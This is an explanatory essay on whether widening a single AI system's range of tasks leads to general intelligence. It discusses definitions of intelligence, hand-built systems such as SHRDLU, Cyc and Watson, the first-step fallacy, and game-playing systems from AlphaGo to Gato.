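# Widening one AI system's range of tasks step by step as a route to artificial general intelligence

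## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at human level or better across nearly all cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. One proposed route to it starts with a single AI system that already does some things well. Its builders add tasks step by step until the system can do almost any mental work that a person can. In 2022, Reed and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described this route as scaling up the data, the computing power and the model, and continually "broadening the training distribution while maintaining performance". Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, quote this description as the view they oppose.

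A *domain* is a group of tasks that share subject matter, tools and rules, such as chess, tax accounting or laundry folding. A system's *domain of competence* is the set of tasks it performs to a stated standard. The standard needed depends on how the system is used. A program that gets 99 tax returns in 100 right may be good enough for a household, but a firm that used it to file a million returns would send out 10,000 wrong ones.

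### Two ways to widen a domain

In 2020 Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguished two approaches to building capable AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task it will perform. In the generalisation-based approach, the system can take on new tasks with little or no task-specific training because it draws on what it learned from earlier ones. Ngo compared the first approach to electricity, which is powerful and general but still needs someone to design each application. His example of the second was GPT-2, a language model that was trained only to predict the next word and then did well on other language tasks.

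Ngo treats these as ends of a spectrum, partly because people divide work into tasks arbitrarily. For example, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, trained against itself and then played humans, whose style differs. This could count as one task or two. Ngo also expects the task-based approach to work for many tasks where data are plentiful, perhaps including most of those in medicine, law and mathematics.

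Ngo's hard case is the job of chief executive, which includes setting strategy, choosing whom to hire and writing speeches. Doing any of these well depends on the company's industry, size, culture, competitors and dealings with governments, and on how all of that will change over decades. Nobody can simulate so much of the world to generate practice runs, and there are far fewer real chief executives than the billions of training steps that game-playing systems have needed for much simpler tasks. Ngo does not rule out a huge effort to train a system directly for the job. But he expects that well before anyone could manage it, developers will have trained systems on other tasks with plenty of data, and that those systems will apply general skills such as planning and quick learning to the executive's job. People also carry over general skills, since little of what they practise as children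 is executive work.

"Widening the domain" can mean either approach, and the two differ in how much work the hundredth domain should take. If builders train for every task, it should take about as much work as the first, since someone must again collect data, build a practice setting and write tests. It may well take more, because builders tend to start where data are easy to get. If training generalises, the hundredth domain should take much less work than the tenth, and some domains should take none. But a drop in work per domain is not enough to show that training generalises. Builders also reuse software and learn from their mistakes, which would reduce the work even if the system had gained nothing from the first ninety-nine domains.

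### How training works, with one example

Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets those values. Suppose a firm wants a language model that prepares tax returns.

*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The text will include some tax guides, but far more that has nothing to do with tax. *Fine-tuning* is further training of that model on a smaller set of examples or tasks. The firm might collect 5,000 returns that accountants have completed and train the model to produce the same entries from the same documents.

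In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the system attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The model now fills in thousands of returns itself, and the steps that led to correct returns become more likely. RL requires an *environment*, which determines what actions are allowed and what each one does. Here the environment is a working copy of the tax software, loaded with a client's papers. RL also requires a *grader*, the program or model that scores each attempt. For a tax return, a short program can compare the tax due with the correct figure. No such program exists for a persuasive letter to the tax office, so the firm may have to use a second model as the grader and accept whatever errors it makes.

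*Transfer* is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. Transfer is positive if practice on tax returns makes the model better at checking expense claims, and negative if it makes the model worse at writing letters. *Forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. *Continual learning* means learning new tasks one after another, including during use, without forgetting.

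A *held-out task* is one that the builders keep out of training and use only for testing. For example, the firm might leave inheritance tax out of training and then test the model on it. An ordinary return from a new client would not count, because it is a new instance of a task the model has practised. Even the inheritance-tax result would be hard to interpret, because the pretraining text may have contained worked inheritance-tax returns.

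Two more terms describe the training set. *Coverage* is the share of a stated set of tasks that a system has trained on directly. A system trained on thirty of the forty kinds of tax return in a set has 75 percent coverage. *Task diversity* is how many tasks the training set contains and how much they differ, so thirty kinds of tax return are less diverse than thirty jobs from across an office.

### Two definitions of intelligence

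Whether widening brings a system closer to general intelligence depends on what intelligence is, and the two best-known technical definitions can give different answers. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, equate it with how well an agent can reach its goals "in a wide range of environments". Their agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and it keeps the coins when it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. With biased coins a better agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The general measure adds up success over all environments:

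$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ an environment, $E$ the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so this definition can't be used as a test, but it still ranks some agents clearly. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, earns a high value in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed.

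Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill at all unless one also asks how the system came by it. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the test departs from the training. He makes the last quantity precise:

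$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{TrainSol})}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

$H(\text{Sol})$ is the length of the shortest program that does well enough on the test. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that produces such a solution when given TrainSol, the shortest program that was perfect in training. The difficulty is zero if TrainSol already passes the test and close to one if TrainSol is no help.

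His argument against counting skills uses the example of a lookup table. The program stores every situation it has encountered along with a good response, and handles a new situation by using the response stored for the nearest one. With unlimited training data it can master any video game, but its ability to generalise never changes, because that depends only on how it measures "nearest". If its builders add a table for a second game, then a third, and eventually a hundredth, its total on Legg and Hutter's measure rises each time. But if each game takes a million examples, the hundred-and-first will take a million too, so the system has progressed under the first definition but not the second. Kriuk (2026), in the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, calls such an outcome "broader narrow intelligence" and applies the phrase to what scale has done for large models.

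The contrast is less stark than it sounds, because Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards learning. An agent that works out that the coins are biased earns more than one that does not, and no finite set of tables could cover their infinite list of environments. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview with Filan (2022), Ngo describes three ways of thinking about generality: acting in a wide range of environments, learning quickly from few examples, and acting coherently over weeks or months. He thinks they are connected because memorisation is not enough for any of them. That seems right for a fixed training budget, but the argument is weaker when builders can keep paying for more coverage, as in the task-based version of the proposal.

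Chollet argues that a benchmark with many tasks still measures skill if the developers know the tasks beforehand, since they can build in relevant knowledge or train the system on them. The strictest held-out task is therefore new to the developers as well as to the system.

Each definition has a weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that definitions based on performance risk being so loose that existing systems trivially meet them, while Chollet's risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. Those puzzles are the ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of his paper. In the third version, a player must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. Frontier systems scored below 1 percent on it in March 2026. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could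 carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 percent when the setup also preserved its internal reasoning between moves. In the second setup, at its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels.

So the lookup table is a poor description of the best systems of 2026. However, the action count covers only moves in the game and excludes earlier training, which would count against the system under Chollet's definition. ARC Prize also does not call the result AGI, which it defines as acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a human does, because the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

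### Why a single system

Skills can transfer between tasks when one network trains on all of them, because every task adjusts the same parameters. In the interview with Filan, Ngo argues for a single system on the grounds that training works very well when a feedback signal adjusts the whole system at once, so that all its parts come to fit together. If a builder trains a hundred separate programs instead, training the hundredth doesn't change the other ninety-nine. "Single" here refers to parameters and training history, so a thousand copies of one model are still one system. As Ngo noted in 2020, copying lets a system work on more tasks at once without adding to the tasks it can do.

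The older alternative is "comprehensive AI services", which Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). It is a growing collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks, including the development of new services. The collection, together with its ability to add services, can then have general capability without any member being a general agent. Drexler holds that broad capabilities are best built by combining well-focused ones, and that a unitary AGI would offer no compelling extra value. Ngo doubted that task-by-task development would reach that far. Drexler's model bears on how hard it is to add new domains, because it predicts that the hundredth could be easy to add even with no transfer at all, if AI does the work of building each new specialist.

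Liao and colleagues try to prove that a system of specialised agents beats one model. They call their first argument the Average Trap. Suppose each of $K$ tasks has its own best setting of the parameters, $\theta_k^*$. One model must settle on a single compromise $\theta$, and its average error then exceeds the specialists' by roughly

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, \lVert \theta - \theta_k^* \rVert_{H_k}^2$$

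where $\alpha_k$ is how often task $k$ comes up and $H_k$ describes how steeply its error rises as the parameters leave their best values. The farther apart the best settings lie, the larger the penalty.

The second argument concerns data. Let $D$ be the number of independent ways in which the inputs to all the tasks together can vary, and $d$ the number for the hardest single task. To reduce its error to $\varepsilon$, one model needs a number of examples that grows as $\varepsilon^{-D}$, while $K$ specialists together need about $K^d \varepsilon^{-d}$. With the made-up values $D = 20$, $d = 5$, $K = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the one model needs about $10^{20}$ examples and the specialists need about $10^{10}$.

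Much of this conclusion is already in the premises. In the comparison, the specialists have a perfect division of the world into tasks and a nearly faultless router, the component that sends each input to the right specialist. The single model has no structure to exploit, so it has to learn across all the empty space between tasks. Liao and colleagues also assume that tasks share no features when they estimate the damage from choosing the wrong specialist. If that were true, practice on one task could never help with another, and the generalisation-based approach would fail by assumption. The second argument, the Average Trap, assumes a network big enough to fit all its training data. Such a network may have settings that suit every task at once, in which case the penalty on those data disappears.

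They acknowledge that a neural router makes more mistakes as the number of specialists grows, roughly in proportion to the square root of that number. They also concede that systems of many agents often fail in practice, which they attribute to badly designed connections between the agents.

Experiments could be more informative here than the proofs. Researchers could give one model and a team of specialists the same data and computing power. If the specialists performed better, and their lead grew as the builders added domains, that would count against the single system. So would negative transfer that persisted as models got larger. The most damaging result would be a broad model that did no better on held-out tasks than the nearest specialist, since shared learning is a single system's main advantage.

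Four questions, put to any attempt at widening, separate these possibilities:

1. What did the builders add? It might be hand-written rules, training examples, environments or a larger model, and only some of these can produce transfer.
2. What did the next addition cost, in labour, data and computing power, compared with the one before?
3. Did held-out tasks improve? Without this, a falling cost could come from better tools, or from automated development of the kind Drexler describes.
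4. What stopped progress? Running out of money or data is a different kind of failure from a new domain that damages the old ones.

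## Hand-built systems: SHRDLU, Cyc and Watson

The earliest way to widen an AI system's range of tasks was to add rules, facts or whole modules by hand. Three systems developed this approach extensively: SHRDLU, which held conversations about toy blocks; Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge; and Watson, which IBM built for a quiz show and later applied to medicine.

### SHRDLU and its small world

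Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1970. A person typed sentences in English, and the program answered and moved a simulated robot arm over a table of blocks and pyramids. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a sample conversation of 44 exchanges. When the person told the program to pick up a big red block, it first moved away the green block on top. When told to grasp "the pyramid", it replied that it did not understand which one, since the scene held three. The person asked why it had moved an object and kept asking why, and the program gave one goal after another until it reached the original request. The person also defined a new word, "steeple", as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid. SHRDLU reported that the scene contained no steeples and, on request, built one.

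The program had three main parts. A parser handled grammar, semantic routines worked out what words and phrases referred to, and a deductive system searched the stored facts and planned actions. All three ran at the same time, which helped with commands like "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". Grammar alone allows two readings. Either the pyramid is already on a block and should go into the box, or it should go onto a block that is in the box. SHRDLU settled the matter in these steps:

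1. The parser proposed "the blue pyramid on the block" as the description of a single object.
2. Because the phrase began with "the", the semantic routines looked in the database for one particular blue pyramid standing on a block.
3. They found none, so the parser dropped that reading and took "the blue pyramid" alone as the object.
4. The parser then read "on the block in the box" as the destination.
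5. The deductive system broke the command into smaller goals. To grasp an object, for example, it checked whether the hand was holding something else and, if so, found an empty place to put that down.

The third step worked because the database listed every object in the scene, so the program could conclude that a blue pyramid missing from the list did not exist. For the same reason, when the user said that five blocks had been to the left of the box, the program could answer that there had been only four and name them. But it had no complete information about who owned what, so it accepted the user's claim to own the blue pyramid. Outside a toy world, a program's information about most facts is similarly incomplete.

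Winograd thought that language could not be studied separately from the rest of a speaker's knowledge, and that nobody could give a program all of that knowledge. He therefore chose a tiny subject, so that he could supply the relevant knowledge in depth and still study general questions about how language works. His laboratory hoped to apply the method more widely. Minsky and Papert (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, named the blocks world and a world of children's stories as the main settings for their experiments, and preferred both to the puzzles and games of earlier research. The laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, written for the US defence research agency, included sections on stronger problem-solving with SHRDLU, vision outside the blocks world and understanding stories.

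Winograd explained why extending the program would be hard. In the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke," "it" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, and the bottle if the speaker has asked for furniture polish. To work this out, a listener needs to know that tools don't mend bottles, that nobody polishes a table that has just broken, and that spilled Coke damages wood. None of this is grammar, and very little of it would help with the next sentence. Winograd wrote that SHRDLU's rules covered "only the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge".

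Adding new subjects would also have complicated SHRDLU's existing vocabulary. Its dictionary defined each word by a small program, and the definitions depended on the setting. "Pick up" means grasp and lift when the object is one block, but "pick up all of your toys" means put them away. Each new subject would have added meanings to familiar words, and someone would have had to write the rules for choosing among them.

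Joining several small worlds raises a related problem, which *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) illustrates with a factory. A program schedules the factory's machines, and someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine can still mill large parts, but that small ones might fall through. The scheduling program describes the machine at only one level of detail, so it can't adapt. Its builders left out the rest deliberately to make the program fast and reliable. Every such program simplifies differently, so connecting hundreds of them requires a great deal of the general knowledge that each one omitted.

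### Cyc

Douglas Lenat set out to supply that general knowledge with Cyc, which he started in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Edward Feigenbaum, his co-author in 1987, was a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. One of these, Dendral, worked out the structure of molecules. For one compound, the limits of three-dimensional space left 42,867,912 candidate structures. The rules of chemical bonding reduced this to about 14.7 million, further chemical knowledge to about a million, and rules for interpreting one more kind of measurement to a single candidate. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that intelligent behaviour depends mostly on specific knowledge. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks.

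Outside their subject, however, expert systems failed badly. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. To address this, Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed the *breadth hypothesis*, which holds that intelligent performance in unexpected situations often depends on falling back on more general knowledge or drawing analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can use general electronics, compare it to leaking water pipes, or try switching it off and on.

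The Cyc team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down what each author assumed the reader already knew. If a sentence said that smelters consume coke, a fuel made from coal, to turn ore into metal, the team recorded that coke and ore must be worth less than the metal. They then generalised: the products of commercial processes are worth more than the inputs. In ordinary logical notation, the general assertion looks roughly like this:

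$$\text{Commercial}(p) \wedge \text{Input}(x,p) \wedge \text{Product}(y,p) \rightarrow \text{Value}(y) > \text{Value}(x)$$

If someone later adds that glassmaking is a commercial process that turns sand into glass, the program can infer that glass is worth more than sand, though nobody has entered that fact. One general assertion can therefore save a lot of labour. In an example from *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) involving about a thousand occupations, a single assertion that any two professions are separate unless one is a specialisation of the other replaced a million such as "doctors are rarely plumbers".

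Most of these assertions have exceptions. "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" is false during heart surgery and in total darkness. Cyc therefore treated each assertion as true by default and only within stated contexts, and it weighed arguments for and against a conclusion. The team reached this design after discarding earlier ones. At first every assertion carried a numerical certainty, but these numbers became unmanageable once dozens of people were making them up for hundreds of thousands of rules. The first notation could not easily express "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", so the team moved to a richer logic. Some additions to Cyc took far more work than typing them in, because the team had to rework what was already there.

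Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that all common knowledge would fit in about a million frames, which are structured entries for single concepts. They reached one estimate by multiplying 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. They based another on a figure from Marvin Minsky, the MIT researcher, of four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood. They expected to need fewer than a million frames, and budgeted 200 person-years, $50 million and about a decade.

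After that, the program was supposed to learn mostly by reading. They argued that people enter knowledge by hand at a fairly constant rate, while a program that reads should speed up as its knowledge grows, because every text relies on things the reader already knows. At some point reading would overtake hand entry. They allowed a further decade for this stage, which would end with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. They called the basis for the overall programme "moderate" and the evidence that it could succeed by 2000 only "suggestive".

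By 1995 the team had put in about 100 person-years and entered roughly a million assertions about 100,000 concepts. This works out to about 10,000 assertions per person-year, or around 45 per working day. They had used half the planned labour and had a tenth of the million concepts. Lenat considered exact counts misleading, though, because Cyc could build new concepts, such as liquid nitrogen, out of existing ones. He had expected Cyc to start learning from text in the mid-1990s, but in 1995 he wrote that the project was still "moving toward the transition point", and he had high hopes for the next ten years.

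The transition never came. Lenat's company, Cycorp, went on writing assertions by hand and sold Cyc for specialised uses. By 2017 the knowledge base held about 24.5 million assertions and had taken well over 1,000 person-years, at least five times the original estimate. The project likely failed because there was always more missing knowledge to enter. If the counts are comparable, each assertion took no more work to enter than before, so rising effort per entry does not explain the failure.

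Lenat and Feigenbaum had described this problem in other people's language programs. The builders supply the knowledge for one text, "but then one turns the page", and the next text needs more. They bet that this burden would shrink after about a million entries. The most useful measurement would have been how many new assertions Cyc needed before it could answer questions about an article on an untouched subject. A fall in that number would have supported the breadth hypothesis. The total number of assertions can't test the hypothesis, because it rises whether the next article needs ten additions or a thousand.

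### Watson

In early 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson searched a large collection of text for candidate answers, scored each with many separate routines, and combined the scores into a confidence level. IBM had tuned the combination on thousands of old clues with known answers, so Watson, unlike SHRDLU, had learned from examples how to weigh evidence for *Jeopardy!* answers.

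In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues judged that moving Watson to insurance or call-centre support would take "significant reprogramming and human scoring of relevant data". They compared this to operating on a person's brain before each new kind of task. A 2011 version of the paper used healthcare as the example of a new field. Adams, the first author, worked at IBM Research.

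*Jeopardy!* suits a system of this kind because almost every clue has one short answer and there is a large archive of past clues and answers. Cancer treatment has no such archive. Specialists disagree about the best treatment, the right choice depends on details scattered through a patient's records, and the outcome may not be clear for years. When IBM built a treatment adviser with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, the hospital's doctors had to supply the judgements. In 2018 the health-news outlet STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and that the system had been trained on a small number of invented cases. A separate project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston cost $62 million, according to University of Texas auditors, and ended before doctors used the system to treat patients. In 2022 IBM sold the data and analytics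 business of its Watson Health division.

These failures don't clearly show whether Watson's method could work in medicine, because the auditors examined contracts and spending rather than the science, and MD Anderson had changed its medical records system during the project. But the work needed to enter the new field fits what Adams and colleagues described. Winning at *Jeopardy!* gave IBM some reusable software and a famous name, but specialists still had to provide the knowledge of cancer.

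### The first-step fallacy

IBM had described Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects several such announcements, including ones about the chess machine Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3. Mitchell connects them to the *first-step fallacy*, a term the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is the belief that AI research has been moving along a single path to true AI, so every improvement in a program, however slight, is a step closer to it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

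Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues more generally that it is a fallacy to assume narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Like Dreyfus, she says that the obstacle people keep meeting along this supposed continuum is common sense. In her account, expert systems were brittle because the specialists who wrote the rules relied on background knowledge that they were unaware of and so never wrote down.

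As a point about evidence, the argument is sound. Let $R$ be the claim that a method can be extended all the way to general intelligence, and $S$ an early success. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(\text{not } R \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid R)}{P(S \mid \text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)}$$

A first success is evidence that a method will extend to other domains only to the degree that the success is more likely if the method extends than if it doesn't. Builders usually choose a first domain that suits their method, so they are likely to succeed there whether or not it extends. With made-up numbers, suppose the method has a 20 percent chance of extending, and the first success has a probability of 0.9 if it does and 0.8 if it doesn't. The success then raises the 20 percent to only 22 percent. Now suppose the system instead succeeds at a task that nobody prepared it for,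 which has a probability of 0.5 if the method extends and 0.05 if it doesn't. That success raises the same 20 percent to 71 percent. The first-step fallacy is therefore a good objection to treating SHRDLU's conversation about blocks as evidence for general language understanding, but a much weaker objection to treating success on held-out tasks as evidence that a method extends.

The argument does not show that no continuous path exists. The monkey comparison is persuasive because everyone already knows that trees stop growing. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose about 41 feet in 1926, lower than many trees, and rockets eventually reached the moon. An observer in 1926 could not have told from height alone which approach would get there. The observer would have had to ask what limited each method and whether more of the same would remove that limit. Dreyfus and Mitchell do answer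 that question for hand-built systems, since SHRDLU and the expert systems both lacked enough unstated everyday knowledge, and decades of work on Cyc did not fill the gap.

It also matters what the continuum is meant to measure. Legg and Hutter's definition gives every agent a score, so narrow and general systems lie on one scale. Dreyfus attacks the further belief that the methods that have raised the score so far will keep raising it. In a 2021 forum thread that the user Eevee opened on Mitchell's paper, Richard Ngo found Mitchell's claim hard to evaluate because she argues for it so briefly. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data and tasks with little. But he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, since it could pick up new tasks from a few examples. Another response, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than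 We Think"*, accepts that the fallacy is real but puts chess at 0.001 percent of general intelligence and GPT-3 at 1 percent. Those figures are guesses, and expressing them as percentages of general intelligence assumes the scale that Mitchell disputes.

A more substantial reply is that the hand-built systems learned little or nothing that they could carry from one domain to the next. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus divided early AI into two schools, one that modelled intelligence on problem-solving and one that modelled it on learning. SHRDLU and Cyc came from the first. SHRDLU could learn the word "steeple", but this did nothing to prepare it for stories. Lenat deliberately postponed learning. His earlier discovery programs, AM and Eurisko, had stalled, and he blamed the small amount of knowledge they started with. Cyc could reuse a general assertion in a new subject, but people still had to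 find and write the assertion. If this reply is right, the three cases are strong evidence against widening a system by hand, but much weaker evidence about a network whose training on one task changes how it performs others.

Mitchell's worry still partly applies to systems that learn. She points out that trained networks often pick up shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that give the right answer on the training data for the wrong reason and fail when conditions change. A system with many shortcuts could pass tests in many domains and still have learned nothing that helps it in the next one.

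## Game-playing systems: from AlphaGo to SIMA 2

Games are well suited to training AI systems because a game supplies its own environment and its score can be used to grade play. A program can play millions of rounds without anyone writing down how to play well. Since 2016 researchers have widened game-playing AI in several ways, but only some of them gave a single system a wider range of tasks. DeepMind applied one training method to more and more games but trained a new network for each. It later trained single networks on hundreds of tasks. Meanwhile, DeepMind and OpenAI both tried to produce so many training tasks that an agent would have to learn general skills.

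### One method, many networks

AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It combined neural networks with search. A policy network proposed plausible moves, a value network estimated who would win from a position, and the search used both to look ahead along the most promising lines. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players in about 30 million positions, then improved it through self-play, in which the program plays against itself. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, explains that nobody had found good hand-written rules of thumb for Go. The knowledge therefore had to come from records of games or from self-play.

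AlphaGo Zero (2017) used self-play alone. It started with random weights and one network, which gave move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a predicted result $v$ for any position. During each self-play game, the search looked ahead and produced better move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ than the network had offered. The game then ended with a result $z$, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusted the weights $\theta$ to reduce

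$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

The first term trains the network to predict the actual result, the second trains it to match the search's move choices, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same procedure as AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original. DeepMind removed this feature because chess and shogi positions don't have that symmetry. These systems used a perfect simulator to work out what each move would lead to, but MuZero (2019) learned to look ahead without the rules. It learned to predict only what matters for planning, namely the reward, the likely result and the good next moves, rather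 than the whole board or screen. DeepMind still told it which moves were legal in the actual position, but not in the imagined ones.

| System | Human input removed | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Starting point | Go | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and hand-made descriptions of the board | Go | Beat the 2016 version 100–0 after three days of training |
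| AlphaZero (2017) | Go's symmetries | Go, chess, shogi | In 100-game matches: 28 wins and 72 draws against the chess program Stockfish; 90 wins, 8 losses and 2 draws against the shogi program Elmo; 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules, when looking ahead | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari video games | Matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and beat the previous best learning system on 42 of the Atari games |

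Some chess experts objected that Stockfish had played with unfavourable settings. In a later match of 1,000 games under revised conditions, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong.

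AlphaZero is a single training method that produced three separate networks, one each for chess, shogi and Go. The chess network could not play shogi, and its weights would not have fitted a shogi network, because the games' boards and lists of possible moves differ in size. DeepMind started each network from random weights and had it play about 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi or 21 million of Go, so nothing learned in one game carried over to another.

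Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, distinguish this reuse of an algorithm from the sharing of trained parameters. They class AlphaZero as reuse of an algorithm, along with DreamerV3, a later method that handled more than 150 tasks with one set of training settings but learned a separate model for each. On the four questions set out at the start, the human labour DeepMind needed for each new game fell steeply, but the computing did not, and none of its systems could play more games than before. Nobody tested the networks on held-out games because they could not have played them.

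### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks with one shared set of 1.2 billion parameters. The tasks included playing Atari games, controlling simulated robots, stacking blocks with a real robot arm, captioning images and chatting. In the same paper, DeepMind proposed to keep broadening the training distribution until it covered any task.

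A single network can only do all this if every task reaches it in the same form. Gato's inputs and outputs were all tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts:

- Text became whole numbers from 0 to 31,999, each standing for a word or part of a word.
- Button presses became numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Continuous quantities, such as the angle of a joint or the torque on it, went onto a scale from −1 to 1. The program divided this scale into 1,024 equal steps and numbered them from 32,000 up. A torque of 0.5, for example, falls in step 768 and becomes token 32,768.
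- Images became a grid of patches, each 16 pixels square. A small network turned each patch into a list of numbers of the same kind that the main network used for the other tokens.

One moment of an Atari game was then a run of patches, a separator and a button press, followed by the next moment's patches. For a robot arm, joint angles and torques took the corresponding places. Gato learned to predict the next token, as a language model does:

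$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{l} m_l \,\log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})$$

Here $s_l$ is the token at position $l$, and $m_l$ is 1 if that token is text or an action and 0 otherwise. Gato therefore learned to produce text and actions, but not to predict its observations. Since many tasks have similar inputs, the researchers usually gave it part of a successful attempt first to indicate which task to perform.

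The actions Gato imitated came mostly from other programs. For the simulated tasks, DeepMind recorded specialist RL agents as they trained and kept the attempts that scored at least 80 percent of the specialist's best performance. Gato's breadth therefore depended on someone having already trained a good agent for each task. Covering more tasks this way takes a lot of resources, and the hard part comes before the general system begins to learn.

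Reed and colleagues scored each control task on a scale where random play gets 0 percent and the specialist gets 100 percent. Gato passed 50 percent on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It reached the average human score or better on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44. At this size, training on a wider range of tasks made Gato worse at Atari. Among the three Gato models the researchers compared, larger ones did better throughout, but they had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time.

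To see whether the training helped with new tasks, they kept four tasks out and then fine-tuned a smaller Gato, with 364 million parameters, on a limited number of demonstrations of each:

- *Swinging a pole upright on a cart.* Pretraining on everything worked best, followed by pretraining on similar control tasks only. Pretraining on images and text alone gave no benefit.
- *Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm.* The order was the same, with smaller differences, and pretraining on images and text alone made the result worse than starting from nothing.
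- *Collecting apples in a 3D maze.* Pretraining on other mazes was already enough to come close to the maximum, so the rest of the data added nothing visible. Images and text did help here, perhaps because the maze looks fairly natural.
- *Atari boxing.* An untrained network learned at least as well as any pretrained one.

Gato's training helped it learn new tasks, but mostly ones close to its training data. Its robot-arm data showed only red blocks being stacked on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60 percent of the time, while a network trained on those demonstrations alone succeeded in 1 of 200 attempts. Without fine-tuning, showing Gato a demonstration of a new task did not help much, partly because it could process only 1,024 tokens at once and a single image could use more than a hundred of them.

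An article in *The Next Web* argued in May 2022 that Gato made human-level AI look further off. Nando de Freitas, a senior researcher on Gato, replied on Twitter that "The Game is Over!" and that the rest was a matter of scale, meaning bigger, safer and more efficient models with better memory, more kinds of input and new sources of data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, objected that a system could perform many tasks without understanding any of them. He pointed to three captions Gato had written for a photograph of a baseball pitcher. One was correct, but the other two described players who were not in the picture. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from using one network for all its tasks.

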